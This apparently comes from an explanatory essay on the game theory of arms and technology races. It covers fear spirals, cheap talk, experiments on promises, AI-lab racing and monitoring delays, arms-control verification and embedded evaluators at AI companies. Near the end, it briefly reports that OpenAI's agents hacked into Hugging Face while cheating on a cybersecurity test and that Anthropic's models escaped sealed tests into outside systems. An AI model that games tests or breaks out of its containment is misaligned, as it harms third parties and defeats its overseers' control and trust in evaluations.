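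The result depends on long chains of reasoning, and Banks and colleagues noted that people rarely think more than two steps ahead. Actors who stopped after two steps would arm only 16 per cent of the time. But experience could take them further along the chain if each disappointment made them more suspicious. Similarly, in an experiment described below, people who could not communicate became less willing to take a chance on each other as they played more rounds.

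### What stops the fear from spreading

The spread of fear can stop if some actors would never arm, because their costs are higher than *d*. Baliga and Sjöström work out this case in *The Hobbesian Trap*. If costs still range evenly from 0 to 1, the cutoff settles at

*μ* / (1 − (*d* − *μ*)).

With *μ* at 0.05 and *d* at 0.5, half of all actors would never arm, and the cutoff stops at 0.09. The 5 per cent who are committed types frighten only another 4 per cent into arming. With *d* at 0.9 the cutoff is 0.33, and with *d* at 1 or more, everyone arms. The share of committed types is the same in each case, and only the harm from being caught unarmed changes. A government that exaggerates the danger of falling behind can therefore start a race without anyone becoming more aggressive.

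Domestic politics can have the same effect. Suppose a leader loses office after holding back while the rival arms, but keeps it otherwise. A leader caught unarmed then loses *d* plus the value of office. If office is worth 0.3 to both leaders and *d* is 0.5, the cutoff rises from 0.09 to 0.2. Baliga and Sjöström call a country with such a leader a limited democracy, and find that it behaves more aggressively than either a dictatorship or a full democracy. In their model, the leader of a full democracy needs the support of the median voter, who is a conditional type and also punishes needless aggression. This gives two full democracies an extra reason to stay at peace.

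Fear also stops spreading if there is a gap in the range of likely costs. Suppose that 5 per cent of actors still have costs below 0.05, but nearly everyone else's cost is between 0.5 and 1, with *d* back at 1.1. The first round of reasoning raises the cutoff to 0.1025, as before. Hardly anyone has a cost between 0.05 and 0.1025, so hardly anyone changes their mind, and the cutoff stays roughly where it is. Actors will still arm if they expect each other to, but fear of the committed types alone is no longer enough to make them arm.

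Baliga and Sjöström's general test is whether *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least *c* for every possible cost *c*, where *F*(*c*) is the share of actors whose cost is *c* or less. If it is, everyone arms, however rare the committed types are. If it isn't, and *μ* is small enough, some actors can hold back.

Fear also spreads all the way only when there is doubt on both sides. Suppose everyone can see that the rival's cost is 0.6. Such a rival arms only if it thinks the actor is more than 52 per cent likely to arm. It has to allow only for the 5 per cent chance that the actor is committed to arming, so it can hold back, and so can any conditional type that faces it.

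An actor can't create this situation just by announcing that its cost is 0.6, because a committed type would announce the same thing.

### How cheap talk can break the spiral

Non-binding messages, or cheap talk, seem unlikely to help. Every actor wants its rival to hold back, so if a message made that more likely, every actor would apparently send it, and it would carry no information.

The simplest attempt at honesty fails. Suppose actors with high costs say "dove", meaning they want peace, and actors with low costs say "hawk". A rival that hears "hawk" will want to arm in self-defence, so the low-cost actors would do better to lie. Baliga and Sjöström prove that a race is certain if the messages divide actors at a single cost threshold in this way.

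They found a less obvious arrangement that works, in which the actors are divided into three groups and the toughest and the most peaceful groups send the same message.

| Actor | Cost of arming | Message | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | low | "Dove" | Arms |
| Fairly tough | medium | "Hawk" | Holds back if the rival also says "hawk", otherwise arms |
| Normal | high | "Dove" | Holds back if the rival also says "dove", otherwise arms |

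The very tough group includes all the committed types. They care about little except whether their rival holds back. "Dove" is the better lie for them because normal rivals are more common than fairly tough ones. Normal actors say "dove" because they want to avoid a race and are willing to risk being caught out.

A fairly tough actor does not want to take that risk, because arming costs it too little to be worth it. But it would still like to save the expense when it safely can. By saying "hawk" it gives up some chance of a peaceful rival, and in return it knows exactly what will happen. If the rival says "dove", both will arm. If the rival says "hawk", both will hold back, because each has just shown that it is not a committed type. (A committed type would have said "dove".)

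The earlier example, with *μ* at 0.05 and *d* at 1.1, shows why nobody wants to switch. Solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations for it puts the boundaries between the groups at costs of about 0.27 and 0.38. So 27 per cent of actors are very tough, 11 per cent fairly tough and 62 per cent normal. These are the expected payoffs of three actors from each way of talking and acting:

| Cost of arming | Say "hawk" | Say "dove", then arm | Say "dove", then hold back if the rival also said "dove" |
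|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.089 | **−0.069** | −0.307 |
| 0.32 | **−0.283** | −0.289 | −0.332 |
| 0.80 | −0.708 | −0.769 | **−0.387** |

Each actor does best by following the arrangement, though the fairly tough one has only a small reason to.

The arrangement works even though it never exposes the toughest actors. When two actors both say "dove", each knows that the other is either very tough or normal, with about a 30 per cent chance of being very tough. At that level of risk, any actor with a cost above 0.37 prefers to hold back, which includes everyone in the normal group. Fear cannot spread from the very tough actors to the normal ones because those in between have said "hawk", leaving the same kind of gap in the range of costs that stopped the spiral earlier.

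The drawback is that very tough actors sometimes arm against normal ones who trusted them. Baliga and Sjöström show that no arrangement based on cheap talk can prevent this without making a race certain, because very tough actors will never reveal themselves.

The outcomes in the example are:

| | No talk | Talk, 5% committed | Talk, 0.1% committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0% | 39% | 82% |
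| Only one arms | 0% | 33% | 15% |
| Both arm | 100% | 28% | 3% |

Baliga and Sjöström's main theorem is that if committed types are rare enough, talk can bring the chance of a race as close to zero as one likes. In the example, they have to be very rare. Someone still arms 18 per cent of the time when one actor in a thousand is committed, and 10 per cent of the time when one in 4,000 is. Without talk a race is certain, so talk helps a great deal, but a government that thinks its rival has a one-in-twenty chance of being committed should still expect someone to arm more often than not.

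A second weakness is that the rivals may not play this equilibrium. If both expect messages to mean nothing, ignoring them is also an equilibrium. In yet another equilibrium, messages are meaningful but both sides hold back only about half the time, however rare the committed types become. The theory shows that talk can work, but not how two suspicious governments would come to attach the right meanings to "hawk" and "dove".

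#### Doves and hawks in history

Baliga and Sjöström find historical examples of all three groups. Before the First World War, Britain hoped that friendly conversation could stop its naval race with Germany, and Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913. Baliga and Sjöström call this a sincere dovish strategy, meaning that Britain would arm only if Germany refused. Germany took a hawkish line, and both countries kept building. In 1935 Britain tried again and got a treaty limiting the German fleet to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's. Hitler was an insincere dove, who signed treaties he did not intend to keep. By contrast, both sides may have been sincere when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the test ban treaty of 1963.

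Their example of a hawk is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later reached arms control agreements with it. This example fits the model less well, because a hawkish message there leads to restraint only if the other side sends one too, and Reagan's agreements came years after his speech. All these labels also depend on hindsight. In 1935, British ministers could not tell whether the German government was a sincere dove, and according to the theory, they shouldn't have been able to.

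Reassurance does not help if an actor wants to strike first even when it believes its rival. When Russia mobilised its army in July 1914, it assured Germany that the move was not aimed at it. But Germany's war plan required it to defeat France within six weeks, before Russia finished mobilising, so waiting to see whether the assurance was sincere could have been disastrous. Baliga and Sjöström note that when the advantage of moving first is that large, the game is more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma, in which talk is useless.

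### Whether people believe each other

In 1990 the mathematician Robert Aumann argued against cheap talk using an assurance game in which both players know all the payoffs. If both hold back, they get 9 each. If both go ahead, they get 7 each. If only one goes ahead, it gets 8 and the other gets nothing. A player should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 87.5 per cent likely to do the same.

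Aumann observed that a player who means to go ahead still wants its rival to hold back, since it then gets 8 instead of 7. A player will therefore promise restraint whatever it intends, so its rival learns nothing from the promise. The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin saw that this was a strong argument but suspected talk would work anyway. Farrell also thought the order might matter. Aumann's argument is compelling when a player decides what to do before it speaks, but a player that speaks first and decides afterwards has some reason to keep a promise it expects its rival to believe.

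Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested both ideas with 252 people in Barcelona. They played ten rounds for money in changing pairs, using three versions of Aumann's game. In some sessions, one player in each pair first gave the other a note saying what he or she intended to do. Other players could not communicate, and some had to choose their action before writing the message. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma to see whether people would keep a written promise when doing so was against their interests.

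| Set-up | Messages promising restraint | Both held back | Both went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | – | 16% | 47% |
| Message, then action | 95% | 86% | 3% |
| Action, then message | 82% | 38% | 44% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message first | 79% | 2% | 82% |

When players sent messages before they acted, nearly everyone promised restraint, kept the promise and believed the other player's. This contradicts Aumann's conclusion that such a promise carries no information. Without messages, the share of players who held back fell from 55–60 per cent in the first two rounds to 35–40 per cent in the last two.

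The results for players who acted first were much less predictable. Of the six groups that played this way, two held back almost all the time, two soon went ahead almost all the time, and two remained mixed. The outcomes differed only slightly or not at all from those without messages, depending on the statistical test. In the prisoner's dilemma, senders who promised restraint held back only about one time in ten, which shows that the messages themselves were not binding.

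Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, reached a gloomier conclusion. They had 160 people in Manchester play two games on computers, with or without messages. When there were messages, both players sent one at the same time. In the first game, a player who went ahead got 800 points whatever the other did, so had no reason to mislead the other player. In the second, which was like Aumann's, a player who went ahead got 900 points if the other held back and 700 if the other didn't. In both games, players got 1,000 points each if they both held back.

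| | No reason to mislead | Reason to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Both held back, no messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both held back, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Players who held back after both had promised to | over 96% | under 50% |

People promised restraint about equally often in the two games, but in the second they broke more than half of these mutual agreements. Messages also made it more common for one player to hold back while the other went ahead, from 27 per cent of the time without messages to 47 per cent with them. Talk had encouraged some people to trust players who still went ahead. The second game requires slightly more confidence in the other player (87.5 per cent, compared with 80), but people played the two games in much the same way when they couldn't talk, so this is probably not the main reason for the difference.

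Charness ruled out different payoffs as the reason the experiments disagree. He ran the second Manchester game with his own method, and both players held back 84 per cent of the time. The remaining possible explanations are the method and the participants. In Barcelona only one player in each pair sent a message, so there was only one promise to interpret. The message was also handwritten, which may have made people more reluctant to break their promise. But two-way messages can work better when players have no reason to mislead each other. In an earlier experiment of that kind by Russell Cooper and colleagues, both players held back 90 per cent of the time with two-way messages and 53 per cent with one-way messages.

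Rivals in a technology race usually both talk, as in Manchester, and may well have decided beforehand what to do, as in the less successful Barcelona sessions, so the 86 per cent figure probably doesn't apply to them. Neither experiment included committed types or private costs, so they cannot show whether real people would sort themselves into the three groups that Baliga and Sjöström describe. They do show that a promise can affect behaviour even when the person making it has a reason to lie, and that this effect is fragile.

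Small changes in how people talk can make promises more reliable. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015) asked players, before they exchanged messages, to sign a voluntary oath to tell the truth. The oath increased coordination by nearly 50 per cent, as senders were more truthful and receivers trusted them more. Information about the other player's past actions can also help. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* found that both messages and this information made cooperation more likely, and that which of them helped more depended on the game.

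### Messages from people who want a conflict

So far only the two decision-makers have talked. In Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), they are silent, and an extremist from one of the two countries speaks in public. The extremist wants their own country to arm and the other to hold back, and knows how costly arming would be for the leader at home. In an assurance game, neither leader can safely ignore the extremist, even though everyone knows what the extremist wants.

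If the leader at home would arm anyway, or would refuse to arm even when threatened, the extremist gains nothing by provoking the rival and only makes it more dangerous. Provocation is worthwhile only when the leader would hold back if left alone but arm out of fear. The rival understands this, so when it hears a provocation, it concludes that the leader is about to arm, and it arms too unless its own costs are above *d*. The leader expects that reaction and arms because of it.

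The extremist's silence also makes things slightly worse. The rival can then rule out an in-between leader, which leaves one who is either very peaceful or set on arming. An in-between leader would have held back in a world without extremists, so the rival has more reason to worry than if there were no extremist. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which the clue is a dog that did not bark.

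With the numbers used earlier (*μ* at 0.05, *d* at 0.5 and costs spread evenly from 0 to 1), both sides hold back 83 per cent of the time if there is no extremist. With one extremist, who provokes the rival 18 per cent of the time, that falls to 65 per cent. Both leaders are worse off, even if they wanted to arm all along.

The leaders could try to agree to ignore the provocation. But each leader, whatever their own plans, wants the other to be peaceful, so Aumann's objection to other promises also applies to a proposal to stay calm. A leader who does not respond may also look weak at home.

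One of the paper's examples is the attack on the Indian parliament in December 2001, which Baliga and Sjöström attribute to militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency. Pakistan's president was trying to suppress militant groups at the time. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. On their reading, the attack was some evidence that Pakistan's leaders did not already want a fight, because militants would have had no need to provoke them if they did. The reading is ingenious, but it assumes that the militants knew their government's intentions better than India did.

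### Games in which arming deters arming

Fear spreads in the model because *d*, the harm of being alone behind, is larger than *μ*, the advantage of being alone in front. An actor therefore has more reason to arm when its rival is likely to arm. The reverse is true if *μ* is larger than *d*. With *μ* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.1, for example, an actor with a cost of 0.3 arms if it expects its rival to hold back and holds back if it expects its rival to arm, as in the game of chicken described earlier.

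Doubt about the rival then has the opposite effect. An actor that would arm against a peaceful rival may hold back because its rival might be committed to arming. This caution encourages bolder actors to arm, so doubt does not reliably bring peace, but it does not cause a general rush to arm.

The hawkish extremist is powerless in this game, because a provocation that made the rival more likely to arm would make the leader at home less likely to arm, the opposite of what the extremist wants. A pacifist can have an effect. If a peace movement shows that its own government will back down, the rival becomes more likely to arm, which leads the government to back down. This leaves the government worse off and its rival better off. Baliga and Sjöström cannot say in general whether this makes peace more likely, since one side becomes more peaceful and the other more aggressive.

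Leaders may not know which of these games they are in. During the Cold War, people disagreed about whether toughness would make the Soviet Union back down or arm faster. Baliga and Sjöström show that their results hold if there is a little uncertainty of this kind, but not if there is a lot. A hawkish extremist cannot start a spiral if the rival is very likely to back down in response to aggression.

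### When the prospect of talks encourages arming

Governments often arm in secret first and negotiate later, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that talks come before anyone arms. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2017) argues that when governments arm first, the prospect of negotiations can make war more likely.

In their model, two sides dispute something valuable, and a war would destroy part of it. Each first decides in secret whether to invest in becoming strong. They then make demands, and they fight if the demands are incompatible. A strong side usually beats a weak one. Wars happen because neither side knows how strong the other is, so a strong side may demand a lot in the hope that its opponent is weak. If the two can talk before making their demands, they learn something about each other and fight less often.

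But the risk of war also discouraged them from arming. Suppose each side had been indifferent between arming and staying weak, because the better terms it could expect from being strong exactly balanced the cost of the weapons and the risk of a destructive war. If talks reduce that risk, arming becomes the better choice, and more actors arm until opponents are so often strong that arming is no longer attractive. Meirowitz and colleagues find that, when weapons are neither very cheap nor very expensive, the extra arming outweighs the benefit of the talks, and the total risk of war rises.

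A mediator can avoid this problem even without the power to enforce a settlement. The mediator hears from each side in private and then proposes terms, sometimes without telling a strong side that its opponent is weak. The strong side then accepts less than it would have demanded had it known. To get honest answers, the mediator also has to minimize what a weak side gains by pretending to be strong. This makes being strong less rewarding, so fewer actors arm.

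The result is purely theoretical, and it depends on war being the main deterrent to arming. In a technology race, the equivalent deterrent would be the danger the race creates. If rivals expect to negotiate a safe way out at the last moment, each may feel freer to build up its position until then. But going ahead with a dangerous technology can cause a disaster before talks begin, which late mediation cannot undo. This is a reason to start talks early, before either side has built up a position to bargain with.

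### When talk is likely to work

The models and experiments suggest that talk is most likely to prevent a race when:

1. **Both sides prefer mutual restraint to being ahead.** Talk failed almost completely in Charness's prisoner's dilemma. If the rivals are in such a game only because they underestimate the danger, evidence about the danger may help where promises can't.
2. **Committed types are rare, and both sides believe it.** Real friendliness is not enough if the rival doubts it.
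3. **Being deceived is survivable.** Even in the successful equilibrium, some trusting actors get caught out. They will take that chance only if *d* is not too large, or if they can discover a broken promise in time to respond.
4. **The decision is still open.** Promises were much more reliable in Barcelona when people made them before choosing what to do.
5. **A tough actor can say that it is tough.** Cheap talk stops the fear in Baliga and Sjöström's model because some actors prefer an honest threat to a false promise. Pressure on every government to sound peaceful would make peaceful statements less informative.
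6. **The people talking are the ones who decide.** In an assurance game, a public message from someone who wants a race can undo the reassurance.
7. **Neither side has armed in order to bargain.** Otherwise the prospect of talks may have helped to create the danger that they are meant to remove.

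## How monitoring and trust decide whether a race stops

Even when two rivals both want to stop, each still has to find out whether the other has stopped. The heads of two leading AI laboratories described this problem at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, according to the newsletter Transformer's article *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down was very hard to get.

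Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take these remarks to mean that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do too, as in an assurance game. The remarks commit neither man to anything, so a laboratory head who meant to race anyway could have made them too. Their model shows why a race might continue even if both men were sincere.

### When each firm can see the other stop

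In the model, two firms advance a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. As long as at least one firm is still advancing, there is some chance of a shared disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Using existing technology carries no such risk, so once both firms have stopped, each can safely keep earning from what it has built.

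Suppose, with invented numbers, that one firm has stopped and the other is deciding whether to advance for another month. Doing so would raise its profit permanently by 2 per cent and carry a 1 per cent chance of disaster. It gains 2 per cent of everything it expects to earn and loses, on average, 1 per cent of it, so it should go on. Once the extra month would add only 1 per cent to its profit, or the danger has risen to 2 per cent, it may as well stop. In general, a firm should stop when

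*g* ≤ *λ*,

where *g* is the proportional rate at which its profit would grow if it advanced past a stationary rival, and *λ* is the rate of disaster. The firm's patience doesn't matter here, because the gain and the loss both apply to its whole future income.

Fudenberg and Koh use this rule to define a limit for the race, the first point at which a firm level with its rival would gain nothing by advancing alone. They compare this limit to the choice of a firm that always believes, wrongly, that its rival is about to stop. Such a firm overestimates what it will gain by going on, because its rival is keeping pace, and continues longer than it otherwise would.

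If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, no equilibrium goes past this limit. Suppose both firms have reached it and one stops. The other sees this and could advance alone, but the gain from pulling ahead no longer outweighs the danger, so it stops too. The first firm can foresee this, so it knows that it can end the race by stopping. Advancing would leave it worse off even in the best case, where its rival stands still. The argument also works for more than two firms, because the last firm still racing would stop, so the second-to-last would too, and so on.

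The firms won't stop at the same time before the limit, because each would do better to carry on alone for a while after the other stops. They may stop at different times, and if they do, both will stop before the limit.

Perfect monitoring makes the race end at a limit, but reaching that limit can still be dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, the rate of disaster starts at 0.2 per unit of time and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. If the firms always split the market equally, both stop after about 1.0 units of time, and the chance of a disaster by then is 22 per cent. If a firm's share of the market depends on how far ahead it is, the limit rises to about 3.5 units. In one equilibrium both firms go that far, with a 78 per cent chance of disaster on the way. Even a firm whose rival never advanced would continue to about 1.9 units, by which point the chance is 44 per cent.

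### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. News of the stop arrives at rate *ω*, so the average delay is 1/*ω*. The news is always true, but the firm doesn't learn from it when the rival stopped. Until the news arrives, the firm can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped.

Their main example has four other quantities:

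| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | Rate at which firms discount future profit | 0.1 |
| *λ* | Rate of disaster while either firm is advancing | 1 |
| *α* | Rate at which a firm's profit grows as it advances | 0.5 |
| *β* | Rate at which a firm's profit shrinks as its rival advances | 0.25 |

With *λ* at 1, a race that nobody stops lasts one unit of time on average before it ends in disaster. The danger (1) is already greater than the gain from advancing (0.5), so the firms are at the limit from the start. If they could see each other perfectly, both would stop immediately.

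Consider a firm that now earns 1 per unit of time. Its expected profits, discounted to the present, are:

| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 1 / *r* = 10 |
| Both race until disaster | 1 / (*r* + *λ* − *α* + *β*) = 1.18 |
| The firm stops, and its rival never does | 1 / (*r* + *λ* + *β*) = 0.74 |
| The firm stops, and its rival stops when the news arrives | (1 + 10*ω*) / (1.35 + *ω*) |

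In the last case, the firm's profit shrinks while it waits for its rival to notice that it has stopped, and a disaster may happen first. If the rival notices in time, the firm keeps its remaining profit permanently. The value of stopping first therefore rises from 0.74 when the rival never notices to nearly 10 when it notices almost instantly.

Stopping first is better than racing forever when

(1 + 10*ω*) / (1.35 + *ω*) > 1 / 0.85.

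Multiplying out gives 0.85 + 8.5*ω* > 1.35 + *ω*, or 7.5*ω* > 0.5, so *ω* must be above 1/15. In general, this minimum news rate is *rα* / (*λ* − *α* + *β*).

Below 1/15, the worst equilibrium is one in which both firms race forever, which makes disaster certain. Neither firm wants to stop first, because its rival would take too long to find out. There are also equilibria in which both firms stop, because each expects the other to stop at the same time. Fudenberg and Koh show that above 1/15, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping.

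At a news rate of 1/15, news takes 15 units of time on average to reach the rival, while a disaster takes only one, so the rival would hear in time only once in 16 attempts. A firm would accept those odds because a safe outcome is worth more than eight times as much to it as a race. If the danger were smaller, the firm would need better odds. With *λ* at 0.6, the minimum news rate is 1/7, and the rival would have to hear in time about one time in five. Impatient firms also need faster news, because the reward for stopping comes later.

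Even when both firms are willing to stop, each would prefer to stop second, because the second firm gets a little further ahead while the first waits for it to notice. With a news rate of 10, stopping first is worth about 8.9. If the rival has already stopped, racing on until the news arrives is worth about 9.5. But if the rival has not stopped, the firm loses about 6.6 per unit of time by racing on, so waiting a tenth of a unit cancels everything it could gain by being second. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when news is fast enough, the race goes past the limit by no more than an amount roughly proportional to the average delay.

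### Rivals who may never stop

So far, each firm has known that if it stops, its rival will want to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh now allow some firms to be committed, which means they never stop. They call these firms "crazy" and the others "rational". Trust is how likely a firm thinks its rival is to be rational. They express it as odds, so odds of 0.09 mean that the firm thinks its rival is about 8 per cent likely to be rational.

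Rational firms can stop in two ways. One firm can stop first and hope that its rival will follow when it finds out. A committed rival won't, and the firm is then left with 0.74 when it could have had 1.18 by racing. The firm takes the risk if the odds are at least

0.44 / (value of stopping first − 1.18),

where 0.44 is the loss from stopping beside a committed rival. Faster news raises the value of stopping first, so the firm needs less trust.

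Alternatively, both firms can stop on a date that each expects the other to keep. Each is then tempted to race on and check whether its rival has really stopped. If the rival is committed, waiting saves the firm 0.44. If the rival is rational and has stopped, waiting costs the firm 5 / (*ω* + 0.6), because the danger continues until the news arrives. The firm keeps to the date if the odds are at least

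0.44 (*ω* + 0.6) / 5.

Here faster news makes the firm need more trust, because checking becomes cheaper.

With a news rate of 0.5, these two conditions divide trust into three zones:

| Trust | What happens when both firms are rational |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | They race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | They may both stop at once, or race until disaster |
| Above 17.4% | They may both stop at once, and there is an upper limit on the chance that they race forever |

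In the middle zone, neither firm will stop first, so the outcome depends on whether both expect the same stopping date. Rivals could use non-binding messages to agree on one, though the model doesn't include communication.

In the top zone, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most the square of the ratio of the minimum odds for stopping first to the actual odds. With trust at 50 per cent, the actual odds are 1 and the minimum odds are 0.21, so the chance is at most 4.4 per cent.

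None of this helps against a committed rival, which races until disaster whatever the other firm does. Trust affects only whether two firms that could stop do so. The thresholds are low only because these invented payoffs make the race almost worthless. A firm that stops at 8 per cent trust will face a committed rival about eleven times out of twelve.

### How faster news can make things worse

Better monitoring makes it easier for a firm to stop first and harder for both to keep to a common date. If trust is low, a modest improvement can therefore remove the only way of stopping. The last column of the table below assumes odds of 0.09, or trust of 8.3 per cent:

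| News rate | Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | What works at 8.3% trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 6.9% | 30.1% | Stopping together |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% | Nothing |
| 1 | 1 | 12.2% | 11.1% | Nothing |
| 2 | 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% | Stopping first |
| 10 | 0.1 | 48.0% | 5.3% | Stopping first |

When the news rate is 0.25, a firm that waits to see whether its rival has stopped loses 0.49 on average and gains 0.40, so it keeps to the agreed date. At a rate of 0.5, it would lose only 0.38 by waiting, so it waits. The rival reasons the same way, and neither stops. Firms start to wait when the rate reaches about 0.43, but news is too slow for either to stop first until the rate reaches about 1.79. Between 0.43 and 1.79, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

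Even at news rates above 1.79, the guarantee is weak. At a rate of 2, the chance that two rational firms race forever could still be as high as 90 per cent. With instant news, it could be as high as 30 per cent. These are upper limits, and the true chance may be much lower, but when trust is this low, fast monitoring alone can't guarantee that a race will stop.

On the paper's figures, the effect occurs only when trust is between about 7 and 12 per cent. A firm with more trust can always stop in one way or the other, and faster news can help a firm with slightly less trust but never harm it. The result is therefore a poor reason to avoid monitoring. But it does suggest that two deeply suspicious rivals who plan to halt on the same day should not count on a slightly better inspection system to make the halt more likely.

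### What the model leaves out

Firms in the model can't restart once they stop. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if firms could, a race might go past the limit even with perfect monitoring, because a rival could threaten to resume. The same threat might also persuade firms to stop earlier, since whoever broke the halt would restart the race. Fudenberg and Koh are still working on this case.

The model also leaves out secret work. News that a rival has stopped is always true, though it may come late. Real rivals can announce that they have stopped and then carry on in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. As with the search for Soviet missiles, finding no hidden work is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough, however quickly the report arrives.

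The two firms start level and move at the same speed, so the model can't show how a leader and a laggard would behave. Stopping would require the leader to give up the chance to extend its lead and the laggard to accept staying behind for good. Since danger in the model comes only from going beyond what anyone has built, a laggard could in principle catch up safely after the leader had stopped. Whether the leader would allow this depends on how much it values being ahead.

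Some assumptions concern the danger itself. If a technology stays dangerous after everyone has stopped developing it, stopping brings less relief. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm should then stop when

*g* ≤ (rate at which the danger is growing) / (*r* + *λ*).

A danger that is severe but steady can't stop this kind of race, because a firm faces it whether or not it advances. When the danger is growing, firms in greater danger race for longer, because they have less of a future to protect. For example, if the danger grows by 0.1 per unit of time and *r* is 0.1, a firm stops once *g* falls to 0.5 when the level of danger, *λ*, is 0.1, but continues until *g* falls to 0.1 when *λ* is 0.9. In the original model, by contrast, more danger always brings the limit closer.

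The danger may depend on both firms, not only the leader. If so, a firm that stops would make the race safer for its rival, which might encourage the rival to continue. Fudenberg and Koh offer this as a conjecture. If it is right, even a stop that everyone can see might not end the race.

### Proving restraint without giving away secrets

The model treats the news rate as fixed, but real rivals can choose how much to show each other and may have good reasons to show little. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) ask why rivals seldom agree to limit weapons when an agreement could usually give them the same outcome without the expense of arming. They argue that the main obstacle is monitoring, which has to reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping to the agreement, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. In their basic model only one side may arm, but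 they show in an appendix that the main results still hold when both may.

In a hypothetical case, inspectors must visit at least half of a country's missile sites to catch a violation in time, but a rival that had seen a third of the sites would know enough to attack them. No number of visits would then be both sufficient and safe. The two countries might be unable to sign an agreement even if both preferred one to a race and intended to keep it.

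Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* also describes the difficulty of proving compliance without becoming more vulnerable to espionage. It adds that rivals have to be open to a deal, at least in principle, before this technical problem matters. Domestic political change might make them open to one. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that the uncertainty caused by such change, for example a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

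Monitoring is harder when a technology also has civilian uses. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe observe that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states want to limit the military ones without giving up valuable civilian ones. States have still made deals covering nuclear reactors, rockets and ships. But if civilian and military uses look alike from the outside, inspectors have to look more closely, and then they are likely to see more of what a state wants to hide.

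AI development is hard to monitor, even though large training projects need large data centres, which are difficult to hide and use a lot of electricity. A power meter could show that a data centre was busy, but not whether its computers were training a more dangerous model or answering customers' questions. To find out, inspectors might have to examine the software and records of what the computers had done. That could reveal how a company builds its models, or what its government uses them for.

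Some people who build AI want governments to work on this problem. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that employees of several rival AI companies had signed a statement calling on the United States to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. They were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them. The statement did not ask any company to slow down, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. They wanted to be able to slow down if necessary. This fits the model, because rivals who wait until a halt is urgent may not have time to build a way to verify it.

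### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Rivals can reduce the conflict between proof and secrecy by letting an outsider inspect each side and report only the conclusions. Like the mediator described earlier, the outsider can learn things from each side that the other never sees. Two AI companies have begun to admit embedded evaluators, though for a different purpose. These are outside experts who work within a company to examine its models and safety practices, with much the same access as its employees.

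Before September 2026, companies had more control over what evaluators could see and publish. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results.

Two sets of embarrassing incidents then put more pressure on the companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts how OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's models had escaped from supposedly sealed tests and got into outside organisations' systems.

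On 12 September, Amodei called for slower progress in AI and promised, as a first step, to admit embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. At the end of the month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document in which they agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The commitment is voluntary, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that such work has no uniform rules.

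Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for this work directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group. Accenture was an awkward choice because a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

A more convincing appointment followed on 15 October, when Anthropic announced that it had brought in six METR employees, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish their findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can make them remove only information in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly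 if it thinks Anthropic has required too many cuts.

The evaluators are not allowed to see customer data, privileged legal material or the design of the models. Anthropic withholds the designs partly because the evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak them. This is a commercial version of the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. The METR team also does not share its work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* adds that Anthropic plans three levels of access for its outside evaluators, some of whom will need permission to publish.

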